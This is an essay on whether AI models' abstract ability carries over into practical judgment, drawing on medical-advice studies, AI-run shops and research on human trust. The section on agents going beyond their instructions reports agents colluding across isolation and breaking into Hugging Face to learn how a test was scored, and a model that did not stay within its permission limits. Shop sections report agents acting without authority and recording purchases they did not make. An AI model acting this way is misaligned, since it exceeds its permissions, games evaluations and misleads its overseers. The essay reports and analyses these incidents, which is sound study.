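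Even more was lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Missing information explains much of the drop in the models' own performance but doesn't entirely excuse it. A good doctor knows that patients leave things out and asks about them. A model that doesn't ask shows poor judgment if the message gave it reason to suspect that something was missing. The study had no group who talked to a doctor, so it can't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same patients.

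A few conversations show poor perception more clearly. In these, the models had the facts but gave them the wrong weight. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case.

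Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the right course of action only 56% of the time, although they could usually name the illness. Incomplete information was therefore not the only problem. Participants in the four groups chose the right action only 43% of the time overall, so this result doesn't suggest that the models had worse judgment than ordinary people.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with real people's results. The models' scores on medical exam questions also poorly predicted how real people did. A developer who relied on either test would have missed most of the problem.

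### Running a shop

An agent running a business receives requests, prices and deadlines, and nobody tells it which ones are important. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the agent Claudius and the experiment Project Vend. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business, and wanted to see how the results carried over to a real business.

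Claudius lost money. Anthropic reported that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

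These mistakes have different causes. The offer for the soft drink is a good example of poor perception, because Claudius could have looked up the price and seen the profit. The discounts are harder to explain as poor perception, since someone had pointed out the problem and Claudius had agreed. It may have lost track of its decision, because the shop's full history was too long to process at once and it had to rely on notes. Or it may have given in to the next customer who asked.

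Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent, Claudius, could now always see what it had paid for its stock and could use a web browser to compare suppliers. Weeks when the business lost money largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which Anthropic compared to the way checklists help employees avoid common mistakes.

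Such a procedure works like a permanent reminder, and it did not prepare Claudius for new problems. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. It was also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which an American law of 1958 forbids. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law either, so the onion contract is better evidence of missing knowledge than of poor judgment.

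Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a kind friend would. That would be a fault in the agent's aims, which better perception wouldn't correct. Anthropic had appointed another agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic thought the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

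Customers who tried to exploit the agents often succeeded. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock. By June 2026 agents had become harder to fool, at least in some ways. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which Fortune journalists had an agent buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter from the hotel to make a request look official, but the agent still refused it.

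Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he didn't think people could do much better than AI at running the vending machine. He has an interest in saying so, and no person ran the same machine for comparison. The conference trial also showed how much the agent's performance depends on the task being simple. When dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

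Running a whole shop is more demanding. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 remained and revenue was about $20,000. Running the AI had cost about as much as the shop took in. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives a larger loss of $62,000 after four months, so the exact figure is uncertain.

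The losses are weak evidence about Luna's judgment. New shops run by people often lose money too, and the rent was $7,500 a month. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, but nobody knows what an experienced manager would have earned in the same place. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that an AI-run café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Here too, a bad location or customers' dislike of an AI-run café could produce the same result.

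Luna's management of its staff is more revealing. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute requests that left nobody to open the shop. It planned the shifts itself, so it had the information it needed to see the problem.

Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the shop's policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the people who reviewed the decision agreed.

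Luna failed to raise the right question itself, but once someone else did, it reached a conclusion that its supervisors thought correct. Petersson considers this failure a persistent weakness of AI agents, which often do not act without a direct prompt, and thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. The episode is the best evidence from the business trials for the narrower reversal claim, though part of the problem was a memory failure, because Luna had lost track of a document.

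A newer model did not solve the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Forgetting the attendance policy might explain why Luna didn't discipline the employee, but not why it saw no issue with the late opening.

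Luna's leniency could also have been defensible. Employees liked its friendly messages, and Petersson told the New York Times that happy employees may be one of the most important conditions for success. He has also said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. An agent that earned more by treating people badly would be clever but lack practical wisdom, so profit alone is a poor measure of judgment. But Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and let the shop close because there was no one to run it, and neither was necessary for being kind to the staff.

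### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Luna did too little without prompting, but the most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that did far more than anyone had asked. In July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

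The agents could hardly have done this without some grasp of their situation. They had apparently recognized that the scoring would decide whether they succeeded, and they worked together to learn about it. On METR's account, the incident looks like cleverness used for a bad goal. It also resembles the reward hacking that Berberich and Diepold warned about.

Someone who holds the reversal claim could reply that the agents overlooked the most important fact in the case, that the computers belonged to somebody else. A sensible employee taking a test would not break into another company to find out how the examiners mark it. But this reply works only if the agents did overlook that fact. If they recognized that they had no right to be there and continued, they saw what mattered and acted badly anyway. Their interest in the scoring is compatible with both explanations.

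The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In the tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do.

The test doesn't distinguish between three reasons an agent might cross such a limit. The agent may not have been told where the limit was. It may have read enough to work out the limit but never considered it, just as the models in the legal study knew the rule about dates but didn't think to apply it. Or it may have recognized the limit and put finishing the task first.

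Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating a task with small changes. In one version, the agent would have no way to learn the limit. In another, it could infer the limit from documents it had to read anyway. In a third, the instructions would state the limit just before the agent had to decide. If the agent respected the limit only when the instructions stated it, its problem would be noticing the limit. If it crossed the limit even then, the problem would more probably be its goals. Improving its perception would then help little, and might make it better at getting around restrictions.

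### Measuring judgment over time

The shops and the security incident unfolded over many steps, and checking only the final answer would have missed much of what went wrong. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to follow an agent through a task. The paper studies epistemic humility, defined as recognizing, acting on and communicating one's own uncertainty.

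The researchers look for situations where an agent meets conflicting evidence. In the simplest version, the agent gets a factual question and two passages that give different answers. In harder tasks, the conflict can arise while the agent searches the web or makes calculations. Another model then reads the record of the agent's work and judges whether it identified the conflict and told the user about any remaining doubt. The researchers also check whether the agent used a tool to try to resolve the conflict.

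The agents had great difficulty with conflicting passages. One running on GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly when the passages agreed and 3% when they didn't. The agents often noticed a conflict, and they mentioned the competing answers most often in the first tenth of a task. But several then did little to resolve it and gave a wrong answer without mentioning any doubt.

Luna similarly wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. Such an agent can see what matters but doesn't remember it when it has to act. This weakness differs from the one in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, where some models missed relevant facts in a short story. Developers might reduce this forgetting with better memory or regular reviews of earlier notes.

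An agent can score well on one of the measures without good judgment. Sun and colleagues count how often agents admit uncertainty when their answer is wrong, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would get a perfect score. When Sun and colleagues told agents to be more humble, the agents often admitted more doubt but answered fewer questions correctly. A good adviser has to be doubtful in the right cases, and users will soon ignore a warning that appears every time.

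*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) addresses this problem by scoring both changes of mind and refusals to change. A model would advise on a case that developed in stages. It should revise its advice when new information matters, such as an audit that reveals a new risk, but keep to good advice when a user only repeats a request more insistently. It would earn no credit for repeating bad advice. Claudius would have failed the test of keeping to good advice whenever it restored a discount because another customer asked for one.

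A panel of specialists, people the decision would affect, and ethical or institutional reviewers would decide in advance which responses were acceptable. More than one set of standards could apply where reasonable people disagreed. At some stages the model would have to ask a question before giving advice, and it would fail the stage if it didn't, even if the missing fact came out later. The test would penalize the chatbots that advised Bean's participants without asking about their other symptoms, if the panel had decided that a question was necessary.

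Piran has tested parts of the scoring in simulations, but has not yet shown that a high score predicts good decisions better than ordinary tests of ability do. The design also leaves out some of the difficulty of real work. A script delivers each new piece of information to the model, whereas an agent in charge of a shop would first have to find out that something had changed. Nobody carries out the model's advice, so it never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

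## What the gap implies for trusting AI judgment

Most people who ask a model for advice will never see how it does on a test like Piran's. They have to judge it by what else they have seen or read about it, which may now include a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Such a proof doesn't show that the model knows whether someone should accept a job offer, though people may easily assume it does. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same mistake among practitioners, whom strong benchmark results can lead to expect similar gains on untested tasks.

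Inferring good judgment from mathematical ability is reasonable up to a point when the adviser is a person. Because of the general factor of intelligence, someone who is brilliant at mathematics is somewhat more likely than average to be good at other things. For a model, the inference depends on whether models that are better at mathematics also tend to have better judgment.

### How much a test result should change someone's mind

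Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much passing a test should raise your trust in an adviser. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think a new adviser is equally likely to be a good judge or a poor one, so the odds are one to one. The adviser then passes a test that 90% of good judges and 40% of poor ones pass. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of these pass rates gives new odds of 90/40, or 2.25 to one, which is a probability of about 69% that the adviser is a good judge.

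If 99% of good judges and 97% of poor ones pass a test, the ratio is about 1.02, and a pass raises your confidence only from 50% to about 50.5%. Even if the questions are far harder than those on the other test, passing is almost no evidence of good judgment, because poor judges pass nearly as often as good ones.

An olympiad mathematics problem might be like the first test for people and like the second for models. If developers train all the leading models heavily on mathematics, a model with poor judgment will probably solve the problem too. Failing the second test is rare, but it would be more informative than passing. Only 1% of good judges and 3% of poor ones fail, so a failure would lower your confidence that a judge is good from 50% to 25%.

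How confident you need to be depends on the stakes. If bad advice would do nine times as much harm as good advice would do good, you should follow the advice only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A 69% chance of being right might be enough for choosing a restaurant but not for signing a contract.

### What people infer from a model's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 standard tests in subjects from arithmetic to law.

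For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other, so they don't seem to think that a model with one right answer is good at everything. But they did generalize between questions that seemed related. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy. People who saw this became more confident that it could tell which of two short scenarios was clearly wrong, but it answered that question incorrectly. In one scenario, the narrator stabs somebody, and in the other, a parent takes games away from a son who skipped school.

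The researchers also trained a small language model to predict people's revisions, and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When the researchers changed the scoring to suit a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become too confident in them.

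That conclusion rests on a small difference, since the best of the eight models scored 0.392. The cautious scoring puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean that people would have given each model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it actually failed. More importantly, seeing one answer did little to help people predict where any of the models would fail.

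Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. They think people project human difficulty onto AI, expecting it to find hard what people find hard. To test this, they used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People averaged 67% and ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

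The researchers then had 911 people predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predict those of a randomly chosen person. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. These predictions were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. People also raised their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one. Similarly, someone who reads an AI's explanation of the Riemann Hypothesis could be misled into trusting its advice about a job.

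In another experiment, practice did not fully correct the mistake. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Yet in their final decision, 34% of participants chose the AI for both when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

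Projection can also make people trust AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person would make. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable error than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. The chatbot was usually accurate, so some parents who turned it down would probably have benefited from it.

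A later experiment makes this pattern look less general. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

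Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of strengths if it is clear to them. People rely on calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In this experiment, anyone could see which diagrams were simple, and participants got a summary of the errors. Someone asking an AI for advice about a divorce has no such summary and may not know which questions about it are easy.

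None of these experiments involves a jump as large as the one from mathematics to advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) comes closer. Its 240 participants used the same simulated AI for three unrelated tasks. The AI was right 90% of the time about pictures, 60% about travel plans and 30% about whether a sentence was grammatical, which is worse than chance. For every ten points more confidence participants had in the AI at the end of one task, they expected its accuracy on the next to be three or four percentage points higher. They then revised their beliefs at only about half the Bayesian rate, so wrong expectations took longer to correct.

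The researchers assume that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a user who knows nothing else about a model can reasonably expect some connection. Participants in this experiment saw the right answer after every trial, but carrying expectations over from one task to another becomes a serious problem when the user rarely learns the right answer to the second task, as with career advice.

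How hard people find a task still partly predicts how well newer models will do it. *CogToM* (2026) compares models' accuracy at working out what people think and feel with how often two experts agreed on the answers. The two roughly matched on most tasks. But on some tasks where the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, models averaged 30 to 80% accuracy. Someone who expected models to be good at whatever people find obvious would usually be right, but wouldn't know in advance which tasks were exceptions.

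### Discounting all practical advice

A simple way to avoid misplaced trust would be to give AI advice on practical matters little or no weight and use models only for tasks like mathematics, code and drafting. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, comes close to this view in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, but patients who learned where the knowledge came from would lose an essential reason to trust the doctor.

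Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but people justified theirs with facts and past events, while the models' justifications reflected which words tend to occur together. Quattrociocchi concludes that models need human oversight because they have no access to the world that judgment is about. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that fluent, confident answers make models seem more accurate than they are. The medical study by Bean and colleagues also supports caution, since people who consulted a model identified their condition less often than people who didn't.

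The argument about the doctor is weaker than it first appears, because it concerns the source of the advice, not its quality. If the doctor's patients recovered more often than other doctors' patients, it would be foolish to go elsewhere. *Epistemological Fault Lines* also claims that models must always produce an answer and cannot suspend judgment, but in some tests newer models have rejected nearly all the impossible engineering problems they were given.

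This policy's main failure is that it ignores the alternatives. Someone who rejects a model's advice still has to decide, often alone and about their own life, and Solomon's paradox suggests that people reason less wisely about their own problems. Raters found GPT-4's moral advice about as useful as Appiah's, and few people can ask Appiah for advice. It would also be hard to get people to follow the policy. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships.

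Another reason for caution would apply even to a model with excellent judgment. Tsai and Ku discuss Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman's argument that AI may undermine people's own practical wisdom. If people learn to judge by making decisions, as Aristotle thought, then a young manager who lets a model make all of them may never learn. This is a good reason for people to make many decisions themselves, though it doesn't justify refusing a model's second opinion on a serious one.

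### General premises from the model, particulars from the person

If models are strong on general truths and people on particular cases, they could divide the work, each supplying one of the two premises that Aristotle thought practical wisdom requires. A nurse could learn from a model that a vaccine spoils above a certain temperature, and would know that the clinic's refrigerator is broken. The person still makes the decision and can check the general premise in a textbook.

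This works well when the person already knows which particulars matter. When they don't, they will leave some out, as Bean's participants did with their symptoms. A tenant who asks about breaking a lease may not mention that the landlord has changed, because she has no reason to think it matters. She can't recognize which facts are relevant without some of the general knowledge she was relying on the model to supply.

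The model could help by asking questions, or by listing the facts that would change its answer. But then it has to notice what may be missing, which is part of the judgment that this policy was supposed to leave to people.

People also describe their own quarrels from their own side. A friend might object that the story sounds one-sided, but *Tailored to you* cites a comparison in which models giving advice were more likely than people to flatter or agree. A husband who describes his wife as unreasonable could therefore get his own view back, restated as a general principle. The policy is safest where someone else can confirm the particulars, as a lawyer can by reading the lease.

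### Trusting by track record

People could ask how well a particular model has done in a particular kind of case, rather than what models are like in general. With the invented numbers from earlier, if an adviser passes five independent tests, each of which 90% of good judges and 40% of poor ones pass, your confidence that the adviser is a good judge rises from 50% to about 98%. If the pass rates were 99% and 97%, five passes would raise it only to about 53%. A short record on cases that poor judges often fail is therefore much better evidence than a long record on cases that nearly every judge passes.

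*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that in several experiments people relied more on systems when they were told, or could see, that the systems were more accurate. But those experiments mostly used simple forms of advice. A long conversation reveals more about an adviser's competence, but it also gives the adviser more opportunities to persuade.

The biggest difficulty is getting a record of how a model's advice turned out. Many practical decisions produce no clear result, and developers often replace a model before its advice has had time to succeed or fail. Dangerous advice may also be too rare to appear in a short record. Suppose a model gives it once in every hundred cases. A user who checked 20 cases would have an 82% chance of seeing none, and would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing any. No individual will collect that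 many, but a hospital or a law firm could.

It can also be unclear which cases are of the same kind. In the Chinese legal study, models did well on recent disputes and badly on older ones that looked almost identical. A firm that recorded both as "contract cases" would get a misleading average.

Even a good track record doesn't show whether a particular piece of advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes following a generally accurate system from appropriate reliance, which requires telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

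Asking the model how sure it is won't solve this. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from one to ten. They recognized the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings poorly predicted which ones they would get right. Adding a misleading detail did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy.

### Training for judgment instead of rules

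The other policies take the model as it is, but a developer can also try to improve its judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes two broad ways to guide them. A developer can have Claude follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivate good judgment and sound values that it can apply in context. Anthropic mainly chose the second. The company uses the document in training to create examples and to rank Claude's responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

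The best argument for this approach is that nobody can write a rule for every case. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that models need to apply broad principles to exercise good judgment in new situations, and should not "mechanically follow specific rules". Aristotle and Kant would both have agreed that rules have limits.

Anthropic still sets some absolute prohibitions for Claude, such as one against helping to make biological weapons, and may give it supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. This mixture is sensible, since a fixed procedure helped Claudius avoid mistakes that people already knew about.

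The main failure is that outsiders, and perhaps Anthropic itself, can't easily tell whether the training has worked. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent. If a rule required Claude to tell anyone with sudden chest pain to call an ambulance, anybody could check whether it did. It is much harder to check whether Claude gave the right weight to a patient's fears. Training on a description of good judgment might also teach a model only to describe it, which would not narrow the application gap.

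In July, months after Anthropic published the constitution, Luna was running on a newer model but still failed to object when an employee opened the shop very late. This gives some reason for doubt, but one lapse doesn't show that the training failed, because the same model might have done worse without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare models that differed only in whether developers trained them on rules or on judgment.

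Users also have to trust the developer's idea of good judgment. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with giving detailed priorities and examples, but points out that the constitution generally puts the company's interests ahead of users'. An AI adviser with excellent judgment could therefore still use it partly to serve the developer.

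### When an adviser owes reasons

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the unproved claims of experienced people as much weight as demonstrations, because experience has taught them to see correctly. If an old sailor says the weather is about to turn, we should take in the sails even if he can't explain how he knows.

The sailor's advice deserves this respect because of his experience, and an adviser who lacks that experience should normally give reasons. A language model was trained on what many sailors wrote and can repeat their sayings, but the sailor is looking at this particular sky. When a model tells someone that a colleague is probably lying, or that a marriage is over, it is making a claim about a particular case and should be able to point to the facts that support it.

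Aristotle values experience because it helps people to see correctly. If a model had a long record of being right about a certain kind of case, that would be evidence that it also sees such cases correctly, and it could be reasonable to follow the model without an explanation. The same standard would apply to people, since Grossmann and Kross's results suggest that age alone doesn't guarantee good judgment.

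A reason helps only if the person receiving it can check it. A model might advise someone to go to hospital because a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The patient knows whether the headache was sudden, and can look up the rest. A model that says only that it has weighed everything carefully gives no reason that anyone can check.

Without such checks, the reasons an AI gives can do harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a question-answering game, the features of an explanation that made people trust an AI differed from those that predicted a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. People are still somewhat critical. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.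 But a bad argument may still persuade people if it is well written.

Even after a model has given checkable reasons, we still have to decide how much its opinion should count. Some philosophers think an expert's judgment should replace our own reasons entirely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues instead for weighing the AI's judgment along with other evidence. That seems right for practical advice, because the person asking nearly always knows some relevant facts that the model doesn't. In an emergency, there may be no time to weigh the evidence, and following unexplained advice is sensible if ignoring it would be much more dangerous than following it needlessly.

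### If the reversal claim is false

The policies depend to different extents on the reversal claim, which could be false in several ways. If models judge practical cases as well as most people do, people who discount their advice would lose a lot of help. The division of labor would also lose much of its purpose, since a person interpreting the particulars might only introduce mistakes. Someone would still have to give the model the facts, but could trust it to identify which ones were needed.

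An AI system with good judgment could still be untrustworthy, though, because understanding a situation better also helps an agent pursue a bad goal, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. As models get better at judging cases, their trustworthiness depends more on what they are trying to achieve.

The claim would also be false if models lacked theoretical understanding as well as practical wisdom. People could not rely on them even for general premises. A nurse would have to check the temperature at which the vaccine spoils as carefully as she checks the refrigerator. People could still rely on mathematical proofs that a program such as Lean had verified, because they would not need to trust the model's understanding.

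If people share the same pattern, the lesson applies to human advisers too. By newer estimates, test scores predict job performance only modestly, so a brilliant mathematician's views on divorce deserve little extra weight. But most of us have learned from experience roughly how far to trust a clever friend, and we have had much less time to learn this about models.

A track record is useful in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on any theory of what models are like. The Bayes example requires only that models with poor judgment pass the mathematics test about as often as models with good judgment, not that mathematics and judgment be opposed in models. That could be true even if every leading model were an excellent judge of most practical matters, since the test would still not help anyone find the exceptions.
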